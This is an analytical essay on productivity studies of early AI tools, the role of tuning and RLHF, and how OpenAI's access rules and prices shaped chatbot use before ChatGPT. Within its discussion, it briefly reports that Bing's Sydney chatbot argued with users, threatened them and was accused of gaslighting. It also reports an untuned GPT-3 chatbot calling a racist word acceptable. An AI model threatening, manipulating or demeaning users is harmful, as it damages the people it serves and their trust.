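(160.89 − 71.17) / 160.89 = 89.72 / 160.89 = 55.8 percent

The 55.8 percent figure is a reduction in time, although Peng and colleagues, and most people who have quoted them since, call it "55.8% faster." Someone who needs 55.8 percent less time can do 160.89 / 71.17 = 2.26 times as many such tasks in the same period, an increase of 126 percent. The difference matters when comparing this trial with studies that count completed work.

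The estimate is imprecise because the groups were small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent. At the low end, Copilot would have cut the average time from 161 minutes to about 127, and at the high end to about 18. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but dropping them did not change the conclusion.

The averages leave out people who didn't finish, 10 of the 45 with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without. If Copilot helped some slower programmers finish who otherwise wouldn't have, their times would have raised the Copilot group's average, and the true reduction in time would be larger than measured. But the difference in completion rates was small enough that it could be due to chance. Five people in the Copilot group also started before setting it up, which would make the measured reduction too small.

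The bigger problem is the task. Programmers have posted many small web servers on GitHub, where OpenAI gathered the code it used to train Codex. The tests defined exactly what the program should do, and it did not have to fit into existing software. The researchers judged the code only by whether it passed the tests. One of them worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, two at GitHub and one at MIT. Random assignment and automated tests leave little room to bias the measurement, but a company testing its own product can choose a favorable task.

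The participants also earned less than most developers in Copilot's market. Most were from India and Pakistan, with a median income between $10,000 and $19,000 a year and an average of six years' experience. The less experienced ones seemed to gain more, as the newer support agents had, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

After the task, the researchers asked participants how much Copilot had helped them or, if they had not used it, how much it would have. Both groups estimated an average productivity gain of 35 percent. The researchers also asked for the highest monthly price at which participants would want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 among users and $16.91 among those who had only watched a one-minute video. Both figures exceed the $10 a month that GitHub began charging the day after the experiment ended, though participants did not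 have to pay the price they named.

Even the low end of the interval is a useful time saving, so the trial, like Copilot's subscriptions, is evidence against the strong version of the case for a jump in usefulness. However, the trial covered only one small, well-defined task and did not measure how much of a programmer's week consists of such tasks.

### Other studies of Copilot in 2022

Other researchers who watched people use Copilot that year found less benefit. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of these studies. In one, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman found that Copilot did not necessarily shorten tasks or help more people finish them, especially when its suggestions were poor. Participants still preferred to work with it because it gave them a starting point. A small study can easily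 miss a real time saving, so this does not contradict the trial by Peng and colleagues, but it suggests that the benefit depended on what people had to write.

Mozannar and colleagues found one likely reason, which is that programmers spent more than half of their time on tasks that existed only because of the assistant, such as reviewing and adapting its suggestions. Barke and colleagues found that people used Copilot either to write faster when they already knew what to write next or to explore options when they did not know how to proceed. Exploring sometimes left them with too much to think about. Because the toy web server task had clear instructions and visible tests, most of the freelancers probably used Copilot the first way.

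Ziegler and colleagues compared survey answers from students and professionals with records of how they used Copilot. The share of suggestions a person accepted matched how productive that person felt better than any other measure they tried. GitHub then adopted this acceptance rate as its measure of usefulness. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), whose first author was GitHub's chief executive, applied it to 934,533 users. They accepted about 30 percent of suggestions. The least active fifth of users, judged by their earlier activity on GitHub, accepted 31.9 percent and the most active fifth 26.2 percent. The rate rose the longer people used Copilot and was still rising after six months.

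That rise is poor evidence for the steady growth in usefulness that Christiano would expect. The analysis appeared in June 2023 and combines months before and after ChatGPT's release. It tracks time since each person started, so the increase may reflect people learning to use the tool, or disappointed users leaving, as much as any improvement in Copilot. Acceptance is also only a proxy for how productive people feel, and those feelings can be badly wrong. The freelancers in the 2022 trial underestimated their gain, while experienced programmers in a 2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

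### Field experiments that began just before ChatGPT

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary programming jobs. It combines three experiments in which companies gave randomly selected programmers access to Copilot before their colleagues. Across 4,867 programmers, those who used it completed 26.08 percent more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 6 to 46 percent.

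| Company | Start | Programmers enrolled | Effect on pull requests | Standard error | Share of pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | July 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Autumn 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |

The researchers weighted each estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise experiments count for more. Microsoft's experiment supplies about two-thirds of the total weight and is the only one that began before ChatGPT came out. However, most of the 26 percent does not describe the period before ChatGPT.

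Microsoft invited the selected programmers by email to sign up. After two weeks, only 8.5 percent had done so, compared with 0.5 percent of the control group, a gap of 8 points. If Copilot raised its users' output by 27 percent, the average for everyone invited would rise by about 0.08 × 27, or 2 percent. The typical programmer completed 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, so a 2 percent difference would be too small to detect. In February 2023 Microsoft sent two reminders, and sign-ups reached 42.5 percent within two weeks. The company ended the experiment in early May because people in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access.

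Cui and colleagues gave extra weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, which for Microsoft was around March 2023. Without that weighting, the Microsoft estimate falls to 10.5 percent with a standard error of 24.8, which is consistent with a large gain or with none. The data from before ChatGPT are therefore not enough to tell whether Copilot helped, but the data from spring 2023 are. Copilot was still completing code then, not holding conversations. However, programmers in either group could have been using ChatGPT by that time, so the 26 percent estimate may measure what Copilot added to ChatGPT.

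The researchers also reported a trial that Accenture had abandoned in 2023, after laying off 42 percent of the participants. Its estimated effect was 39 percent fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21.3 percent. As in the earlier studies, the newest employees seemed to gain the most, although the difference was not statistically significant.

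The gap between Copilot's gains in the laboratory and in the office is wider than the usual comparison of 56 percent with 26 percent suggests, because the first figure measures time saved and the second measures extra output. Freelancers who took 56 percent less time on a toy task could do 126 percent more such tasks in the same time, while employees completed 26 percent more pull requests. Cui and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps more with some kinds of coding than others, and that programmers spend much of their week on work other than coding. Both explanations probably apply.

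### Smaller gains in later research

Later studies have found the same pattern. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies that compared programmers with and without AI tools. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The effect was 0.33 overall, 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in studies inside companies and 0.01 in studies of open-source projects. The last two were not distinguishable from zero. Higher-quality studies also tended to find smaller effects, though that difference could be chance.

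METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found the sharpest reversal. In its randomized trial in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent longer, even though their tools were far better than the Copilot of 2022. Unlike the freelancers, who had started almost from nothing, they had years of knowledge about their projects that the tools lacked.

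METR (2026) then ran a larger trial with newer tools. It estimated that ten programmers who had returned from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and that 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both intervals include zero. METR considered the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks in a study that paid $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

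Faster coding may also fail to bring an equal gain in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, the same approach as in the customer-support study. Programmers became more productive at coding, but the companies' software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

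*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI tools give real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse on older, established software. This would explain most of the disagreement, including the contrast between the toy web server and METR's open-source projects. It remains a conjecture because none of the studies reviewed was designed to test it.

Researchers do not agree on what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) counted 187 different indicators of productivity in the literature on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically used about five. Results based on people's opinions were more positive than those based on objective measurements. The review left out anything published before 2023 as "predating the LLM-assistant period," which excludes most of the research on Copilot from 2022,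 even though Copilot already had hundreds of thousands of subscribers that year.

These corrections apply much more to the Copilot trial than to the customer-support study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the problems people solved in their real jobs over several months, so their result already includes the friction that laboratory tasks leave out. Their 15 percent gain is smaller than the Copilot trial's, but it is stronger evidence that AI tools raised productivity before ChatGPT.

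### Why the results do not form a trend

Both early studies found sizeable gains. The table lists all the results by date so that readers can look for a trend. Each result is converted into a change in the amount of work done in a given time.

| When people worked | Who they were | Tool | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 to 2021 | Support agents in their jobs (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Suggested replies | +15% |
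| Spring 2022 | Freelancers on a toy task (Peng and colleagues) | Copilot | +126% |
| Mostly spring 2023 | Microsoft programmers in their jobs (Cui and colleagues) | Copilot | +27% |
| Early 2025 | Experienced open-source programmers (METR) | Newer AI tools | −16% |
| Late 2025 | Ten of the same programmers (METR) | Newer tools, including agents | +22% |

The swings in the table must come largely from differences in the people, tasks and measures, because models improved greatly over the same years in which the measured gains fell steeply within a year of their 2022 peak and turned negative by early 2025. The rise from 15 to 126 percent between 2020 and 2022 is no more reliable as a trend than the later fall. Support agents resolving customers' problems and freelancers writing a web server have no common scale on which one tool could be twice as useful as another.

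Maier and colleagues did the same exercise more carefully, adding studies to their pooled estimate in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025. The estimate settled at a modest gain instead of growing as models improved. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But a running average changes slowly, and the newer studies may have tested harder work, so the estimate could miss improvements in the tools.

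Showing a trend would require giving similar people the same task with successive versions of a tool. METR recently began doing this. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures the progress from one model to the next, not the total benefit of either.

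The closest equivalent for the GPT-3 years is a check in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which compared agents who got the tool earlier with agents who got it later and may have had a newer version of the model. The two groups had similar gains. But most of the agents started within a few months of one another, which is too short a period to reveal gradual improvement, and all of them started long before text-davinci-002 came out.

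## How far the earlier products already relied on tuned models

The support assistant that raised agents' output by 15 percent ran on a version of GPT-3 that its supplier had trained further on the company's own chats. This matters because Christiano and Habryka disagree about what tuning added to language models, and only early products that used untuned models can show how useful models were without it.

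### What each product ran on

Latitude fine-tuned Dragon, the GPT-3 model it sold to *AI Dungeon* players, on the game's own data, according to AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*. Some people then used the game as a cheap way to try GPT-3, but Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that it was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" because Latitude had tuned the model on text adventures and chosen settings to suit them. The first passage after a player's custom opening also came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door into OpenAI's API. Latitude's announcement included no results from its side-by-side tests, so it is unclear how much better Dragon was than GPT-3 with a good prompt.

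Copilot's model had far more extra training. Chen and colleagues used the HumanEval coding test to compare Codex with general models whose training text already included some code. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, did about as well as a Codex model with 85 million, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, roughly matched a Codex model with 300 million. Specialized training therefore improved results about as much as a 20- to 30-fold increase in size.

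OpenAI did not say exactly which Codex model Copilot used. The developer behind iter.ca compared the two that OpenAI offered through its API and inferred that Copilot ran on a variant of cushman-codex, the smaller and faster one. That would fit GitHub's need to keep up with users' typing. In February, GitHub (2023) said that 46 percent of Copilot users' code came from the tool, and credited Copilot's recent gains partly to a newer Codex model.

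The support assistant had the most elaborate tuning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the supplier fine-tuned a GPT model on conversations labeled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The labels also marked conversations by agents the company considered top performers. The supplier then trained the model further to favor replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents, using a process the economists call similar in spirit to InstructGPT's.

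Training on dialogues and then on human judgments is close to how OpenAI later trained ChatGPT. If the support assistant had both stages from the start, the earliest measured productivity gain from a GPT model came from something like a chat-tuned model built for a single company. But the economists do not say when each stage was added. Most agents got the tool before or around the time OpenAI put its first instruction-tuned model into the API. OpenAI had been working on RLHF for years by then, so the assistant may have had both stages from the start, but the supplier may also have added the last one partway through the study.

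The copywriting tools are the hardest to classify. Rogenmoser said that Jasper began on GPT-3 with no tuning of its own. Developers could use either base or instruction-tuned models throughout 2022, and it is unclear which ones Jasper and Copy.ai used in any given month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists four base models and eight instruction-tuned ones among the older models it planned to retire in January 2024. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised to move applications that still used the base models to new base models automatically. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes these replacements as "not trained with instruction following," so some developers presumably still wanted plain completion.

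| Product | Model | Further training | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon's Dragon | GPT-3 | Text adventures | How much the tuning helped |
| Copilot | A production version of Codex | Public code | Which version, and what else went into it |
| Support assistant | A recent GPT, probably GPT-3 | Labeled chats, then a process like InstructGPT's | When each stage happened |
| Jasper in early 2021 | GPT-3 | None, according to its founder | When it began using tuned models |

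Of these four, only early Jasper is fairly direct evidence about an untuned model. As far as Chen and colleagues describe it, Codex learned to predict code and had no training in how to respond to people. Copilot is therefore evidence that a model could be useful without instruction tuning, but it shows little about what GPT-3 itself could do for programmers.

### Tuning that spread from narrow to general uses

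These details suggest a third reading, that tuning mattered all along but at first worked for only one job at a time. A company with many examples of a job, such as code or support chats, could make a model useful for that job. Instruction tuning then did something similar for requests in general, and ChatGPT made the result available to the public.

On this reading, Habryka is right that tuning made the difference but wrong that the difference arrived in November 2022. Christiano is also right that usefulness was rising earlier, but he emphasized better underlying models, while this reading attributes part of the rise to particular companies with particular data.

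General tuning could have a wide effect for little money. OpenAI collected code from 54 million repositories to train Codex, which helped programmers. InstructGPT needed only a small fraction as much data, and almost any customer found it easier to use than GPT-3. With InstructGPT, a copywriting firm or a software startup no longer needed its own examples to get a usable answer to a plain request.

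One problem with the claim that tuning drove usefulness is that "tuning" covers very different things. OpenAI's argument that tuning unlocks abilities a model already has may be true of InstructGPT, but it does not describe Codex well, because Codex mostly learned something new. GPT models of about the same size as GPT-Neo and GPT-J solved almost no HumanEval problems even with 100 tries at each, so they had little ability to unlock, although Chen and colleagues had seen the full-sized GPT-3 write simple programs. If teaching a model a subject and teaching it to follow requests both count as tuning, then nearly every improvement after 2020 was tuning, and the claim becomes hard to refute.

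Jasper is another exception, because its first customers paid for a model it had not tuned, and its later fine-tuning did not always help. *AI Dungeon* is a weaker exception, because Latitude did tune its model but published no evidence that players would have left without the tuning.

So the third reading fits code well and customer support fairly well, but not advertising copy. That may be because a base model trained on web pages had many advertisements and blog posts in its training data, but none of the support company's chats.

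### What RLHF added to text-davinci-002

It is not possible to tell from the products how much RLHF mattered, because the ones whose training is public either did without it or combined it with other training. OpenAI's two main text models of 2022 are a better test. Christiano considered the qualitative difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest. Relevancy22's *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's documentation, likewise describes text-davinci-002 as having "similar capabilities" to its successor but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Both models had a limit of 4,097 tokens and training data up to June 2021.

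However, the comparison does not set a model with human feedback against one without it, because OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 partly on model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Human judgment therefore shaped both models, in different ways. If p(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, then training on top-rated answers pushes the model toward

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · a(x, y)

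where a(x, y) is the chance that contractors give the answer a top rating, and ∝ means "proportional to." RLHF pushes it toward

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward model's score and β sets how heavily the training penalizes changes from the starting model. These are ideal results, which real training only approximates.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Both always get top ratings, but one is slightly better and scores 1.1 points higher. Training on top-rated answers leaves the odds even, because both pass the filter. RLHF with β at 0.5 (an invented value) makes the better answer about nine times (exp(2.2)) as likely as the other. Answers that score far below the rest almost disappear.

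This may be why people who compared the two models came away with different views of RLHF. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed that supervised tuning and RLHF were about equally good at producing good answers, but that RLHF was better at avoiding bad ones. Someone trying a few ordinary prompts would mostly see the similarly good answers, while a company releasing a public chatbot would care more about avoiding bad ones.

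RLHF may also not have been the only thing that changed. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so two models could differ in their data as well as their method. RLHF came after a stage of supervised training, and OpenAI may have started it from a model already tuned much like text-davinci-002. The modest difference is therefore best understood as the effect of adding RLHF to a model that was already well tuned, rather than the effect of tuning in general.

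### The argument over Sydney

Habryka's counterexample was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It called itself by its development name, Sydney, and it argued with users and sometimes threatened them. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. Sydney seemed "economically unviable" to him, while ChatGPT had withstood months of people trying to break it, so he concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one.

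One participant replied that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, pointing out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though both were trained without RLHF. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but remained skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

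The claim that Sydney lacked RLHF began with Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, who guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. ChatGPT had been out for little more than two months, which seemed too short a time for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system. Sydney's repetition and its tendency to get stranger as a conversation went on were also typical of base models. When a model trained by imitation makes one odd remark, that remark becomes part of the conversation it has to continue, which makes another more likely.

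Microsoft soon confirmed half of this guess. On the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March 2023, a Microsoft vice president said that people using the new Bing had been on an early version of the model for five weeks, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*. Gwern considered the other half confirmed too, after a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. The report makes the guess more likely, but "more training" could mean several things.

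The other evidence is just as indirect. A Microsoft manager who described the safety work mentioned fine-tuning and tests with simulated hostile users, but not reinforcement learning. However, RLHF is a kind of fine-tuning, and people often leave such details out of a general talk. On March 1 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote that a new setting switched between "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models," so Microsoft was evidently using RLHF by then. Habryka would expect this if the company had needed RLHF to fix Sydney, but it would also be true if Sydney had had some RLHF from the start.

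Parakhin has since given another reason for Sydney's behavior. In Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, a 2026 interview, he said his team had worked hard to make Sydney's personality polite but a little edgy, because they had learned that this draws people in. He also said Microsoft had first released Sydney in India on Turing-Megatron, a model it had developed with Nvidia, and that people there were already complaining that the chatbot was gaslighting them. So at least some of the unpleasantness came before OpenAI's model and was partly a side effect of a design choice. He did not discuss RLHF in that part of the interview.

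In 2023 Parakhin had also blamed a fault in how the software marked who had said what. In long conversations the model stopped distinguishing the speakers and continued the argument as if it were completing a script. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, a quick fix that needed no new training.

Since GPT-4 was the stronger model, Sydney shows that a better underlying model is not enough to make a well-behaved chatbot. This counts against Christiano's view that weak models had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Sydney is much weaker evidence for RLHF in particular, because even if Gwern was right, it differed from ChatGPT in personality and access to live search results as well as training, and Microsoft had built it in a hurry.

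### A comparison that would isolate tuning

By the end of 2022, OpenAI had most of the models needed to separate the effect of tuning from that of a better base model.

| Model | Underlying model | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Imitation of written and top-rated answers |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of written and top-rated answers |
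| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |

The difference between davinci and text-davinci-001 roughly shows the effect of supervised tuning on GPT-3, and the difference between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 roughly shows the effect of the newer underlying model. The developer who saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 was seeing both effects. Few users could have known this, because OpenAI did not reveal until late 2022 that text-davinci-002 had a new underlying model.

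OpenAI presented code-davinci-002, an untuned model, as a model for completing code, but some users thought it was also the best of the GPT-3.5 line at many tasks in ordinary language. It was free during its beta, while the tuned text-davinci-002 cost money, so comparing how many people used each model would mix up the effects of tuning and price.

A clean test would give everyone the same free website and randomly assign each visitor to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. The first would be the base model with a hidden script that introduces a helpful assistant and makes the visitor's message the next line of a dialogue. The second would add supervised tuning on good conversations, and the third would add RLHF. Without the script, the test would mostly measure how few people know how to write prompts, a problem any competent company would have solved for them.

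The researchers would measure how many visitors came back a month later, how quickly they finished assigned tasks, and how often conversations went badly wrong. Neither the InstructGPT experiments nor METR's test of GPT-4 involved people using the models for their own work.

If Habryka is right, the third version would keep far more of its visitors than the other two. Christiano expected good supervised training to do nearly as well as RLHF, so the second and third versions would keep similar shares. If tuning mainly gave everyone what specialists already had, the scripted base model should do about as well as the others on stories and advertising copy but worse on most other requests. If it kept nearly as many visitors as the others on all kinds of requests, ChatGPT's success would be due mostly to the website and the price.

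## Whether access rules, price and interface held usage down

Nobody ran that test, and for most of the period no outside company could have opened such a site without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI had to approve each developer and then each application, and it charged for every token. Low use before ChatGPT is poor evidence that the models were weak if these barriers kept people away, but better evidence if people stayed away even where the barriers were low.

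### From approved customers to open sign-up

When OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, it limited access to approved customers and uses, and reviewed every application before it went live. Reviewers considered how risky and how open-ended each application was. The second criterion counted against chatbots that could discuss any topic, which were among the most open-ended applications.

Developers learned whether OpenAI would allow their application only when OpenAI reviewed it, after they had built it. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, therefore told readers to study OpenAI's guidelines before investing much time. According to Packt's *Completing the pre-launch review request*, also in the book, OpenAI asked on the review form for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and the developer's plans for growth.

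OpenAI loosened these rules in steps, most of which appear in the changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2021 | Clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts |
| November 18, 2021 | Ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries |
| January 19, 2022 | Simplified its rules on copywriting and article writing |
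| September 1, 2022 | Cut the price of its largest standard model by two-thirds |
| October 25, 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval, if they followed its policies |
| November 9, 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register their applications |
| November 30, 2022 | Released ChatGPT |

OpenAI still restricted the use of GPT-3 after it ended the waiting list. It reviewed applications before launch, and its new content rules banned adult material, political campaigning and several other categories. It is also unclear whether ending the list brought in many developers, because OpenAI counted "tens of thousands" in March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, and used the same phrase that November.

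OpenAI also limited approved applications. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists token quotas, rate limits and a maximum length for each output. OpenAI had capped the length because it feared that people would use GPT-3 to write long pieces of disinformation. When it tested longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke its rules.

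### The limit on open-ended chatbots

OpenAI was much stricter with chatbots than with advertising copy. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described Raven, an open-ended chatbot they were building. Someone who appears to be an OpenAI employee replied that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case."

Another participant objected that the written guidelines were less absolute, and quoted them. They banned romantic and sexual chatbots. OpenAI occasionally approved bots for other social conversation, but only with very strong controls, such as reliably keeping the bot to a few set topics. General friendship bots had to meet the same standard. The employee then described that standard as high, which left it unclear whether anyone could meet it. In practice, the exception hardly mattered to someone who wanted to build something like ChatGPT, because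 a bot confined to a few topics is a different product.

The developer of Raven decided to keep it a research project for the foreseeable future because of the rules and OpenAI's rate limits. The limits were a problem because Raven made at least a dozen API requests for every chat message.

In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another thread on the forum, a developer complained that a change in OpenAI's rules had barred the team's half-built application. The reply was that OpenAI limited chatbots to a clear business or user purpose because they might give false medical information, encourage self-harm or spread prejudice. The developer suspected that OpenAI mostly wanted to avoid bad publicity.

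A third developer in that thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 for fun. It gave very good answers about where to go in Hawaii. But when the developer asked whether it was racist to use a certain racist word, it said no, however the question was phrased. The team had not switched on OpenAI's content filter, but the example shows why OpenAI was nervous. OpenAI restricted chatbots partly because of how its models behaved, so weak models and access rules are not entirely separate explanations for limited usage.

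Better training could have increased use indirectly, by making OpenAI willing to give more people access. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list, it credited its progress on safeguards. It listed the instruction-tuned models among the past year's improvements, along with a free content filter and a review process. This supports Habryka's argument that a company can release a chatbot to the public only if its worst answers are rare.

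### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened a GPT-3 chatbot to the public anyway. He got into the GPT-3 beta in the summer of 2020 with a login that a Twitter follower had sent him, and used it to build a site called Project December. Jason Fagone described the site in *The Jessica Simulation*, a 2021 story in the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

Users could talk to a ready-made character, such as the friendly Samantha, or create one by writing an introductory paragraph and a sample of the character's speech. The software sent this text to the model along with the conversation so far, and the model continued the script. Rohrer said in a 2021 podcast interview published by CodeNewbie that GPT-3 often wrote the human's next line as well, so he had to filter it out. He also blocked replies that repeated the character's last line or echoed the user's, because a model that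 has repeated itself once tends to keep doing it.

Rohrer found that GPT-3 was better suited to conversation than to long passages. He said it might begin a pie recipe sensibly and end by adding a ground-up mouse. In a dialogue, the human's messages brought it back on topic every few sentences. Used this way, a model that OpenAI had not trained for dialogue could hold a conversation that some people found absorbing.

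In September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Canada, made a character based on his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. Their first conversation lasted ten hours, including time he spent asleep, and he returned to it over several months. Another user created about 125 characters. The results were uneven. Barbeau had found another character, Samantha, too clingy, and a character based on Shakespeare rambled.

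Few people noticed the site in its first year, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). That changed when the *Chronicle* published Barbeau's story in July 2021. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of the story OpenAI raised concerns that users could create racist or sexual characters. It required him to add an automated monitoring tool, among other conditions, but he refused because he regarded the conversations as private. On September 1 he posted that he had received "Samantha's death sentence" by email. The site moved to weaker models, and he eventually shut Samantha down.

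Project December is good evidence that some people wanted to chat with GPT-3 and that OpenAI's rules stopped them. It is weaker evidence that the rules held back a large audience. The site had been open for about a year, at $5 for an account, before OpenAI intervened, and it had stayed obscure, though Rohrer was running it on a borrowed login and had little reason to advertise. It also offered companionship and role-play, while many people would use ChatGPT to get help with something. Nobody knows how far the site would have grown after the *Chronicle* story, because OpenAI cut it off within about two months.

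### What one long chat cost

Rohrer called GPT-3 a precious resource and charged accordingly. An account came with 1,000 credits. A GPT-3 character given 100 credits, worth 50 cents, lasted about 16 replies and then "died." Barbeau's first conversation used 45 percent of a character's 1,000 credits, or about $2.25.

The cost was high because the software sent the whole conversation again for each new reply, and OpenAI charged for the text sent in as well as the text that came out. Suppose the opening script is s tokens long and each exchange, meaning one message and one reply, adds m tokens. After n exchanges, OpenAI has billed for

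total tokens = n·s + m·n(n + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n, so a conversation twice as long costs nearly four times as much. The growth stops when the conversation reaches the model's length limit.

For almost two years, OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, its largest GPT-3 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*. Angela (2022), an OpenAI employee, announced in *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* that the price would fall to $0.02 on September 1, 2022. The price of fine-tuned models did not fall.

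The table shows the cost of two chats, assuming a 100-token script and 100 tokens (about 75 words) per exchange. Curie was a smaller, weaker model that cost a tenth as much as Davinci.

| Chat | Tokens billed | Before September 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exchanges, Davinci | 2,000 | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| 30 exchanges, Davinci | 49,500 | $2.97 | $0.99 |
| 30 exchanges, Curie | 49,500 | $0.30 | $0.10 |

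The long chat contains about 2,250 words of conversation, but OpenAI would have billed for more than 37,000. If the company selling a $10 monthly subscription kept nothing for itself, the subscription would have covered three such chats at the old price and ten at the new one.

Tuning also made conversations cheaper. According to OpenAI, instruction-tuned models need fewer worked examples in the prompt. If a base model needed a 500-token script to behave well, instead of 100 tokens, the long chat would have cost another 72 cents at the old price.

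ChatGPT was free to use. A startup that gave a million people one long chat each would have owed OpenAI about $3 million before September 2022 and about $1 million afterward. Jasper, which raised $125 million that October, could have afforded this. But ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and giving each of them one long chat a month would have cost $99 million a month, which would have used up Jasper's new money in less than six weeks.

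OpenAI did not have to pay its own list price. It also cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 percent between December 2022 and March 2023, according to its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. OpenAI could therefore offer a free chatbot of that size when its customers could not. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* attributed much of the hype about ChatGPT to the fact that anyone could use it at OpenAI's expense.

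### Ten months in the API

In the January 2023 interview, partly transcribed in the LessWrong post, Altman said that OpenAI had had "the model for ChatGPT" in the API for perhaps ten months. He said OpenAI had kept encouraging developers to build a dialogue product on it, but nobody quite did. He thought "the pieces were there for a while."

OpenAI made instruction-tuned models the default in its API at the end of January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Text-davinci-002, which was more closely related to ChatGPT, arrived in mid-March, so the relevant gap may be closer to eight and a half months.

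One reader replied that OpenAI had long disallowed most of the interesting uses of chatbots. The changelog partly supports this. For almost nine of the ten months, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching anything, and OpenAI dropped that requirement on October 25, only 36 days before ChatGPT came out. The changelog has no entry about chatbots, so it is unclear how long into 2022 the old limits on them lasted. Altman may have been encouraging chat products with a narrower purpose, such as customer service, which OpenAI did allow. But a startup that took his advice and proposed a general assistant in early 2022 had good reason to expect a refusal.

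Whether the ten months matter to the dispute over tuning depends on how good the API model was at conversation. If it was nearly as good as ChatGPT, a small difference in training is a poor explanation for why nobody made a popular chatbot from it in most of a year on sale, while ChatGPT attracted a million people in five days. Something else must then have caused most of the difference, and the obvious candidates are the free website, the price and the rules.

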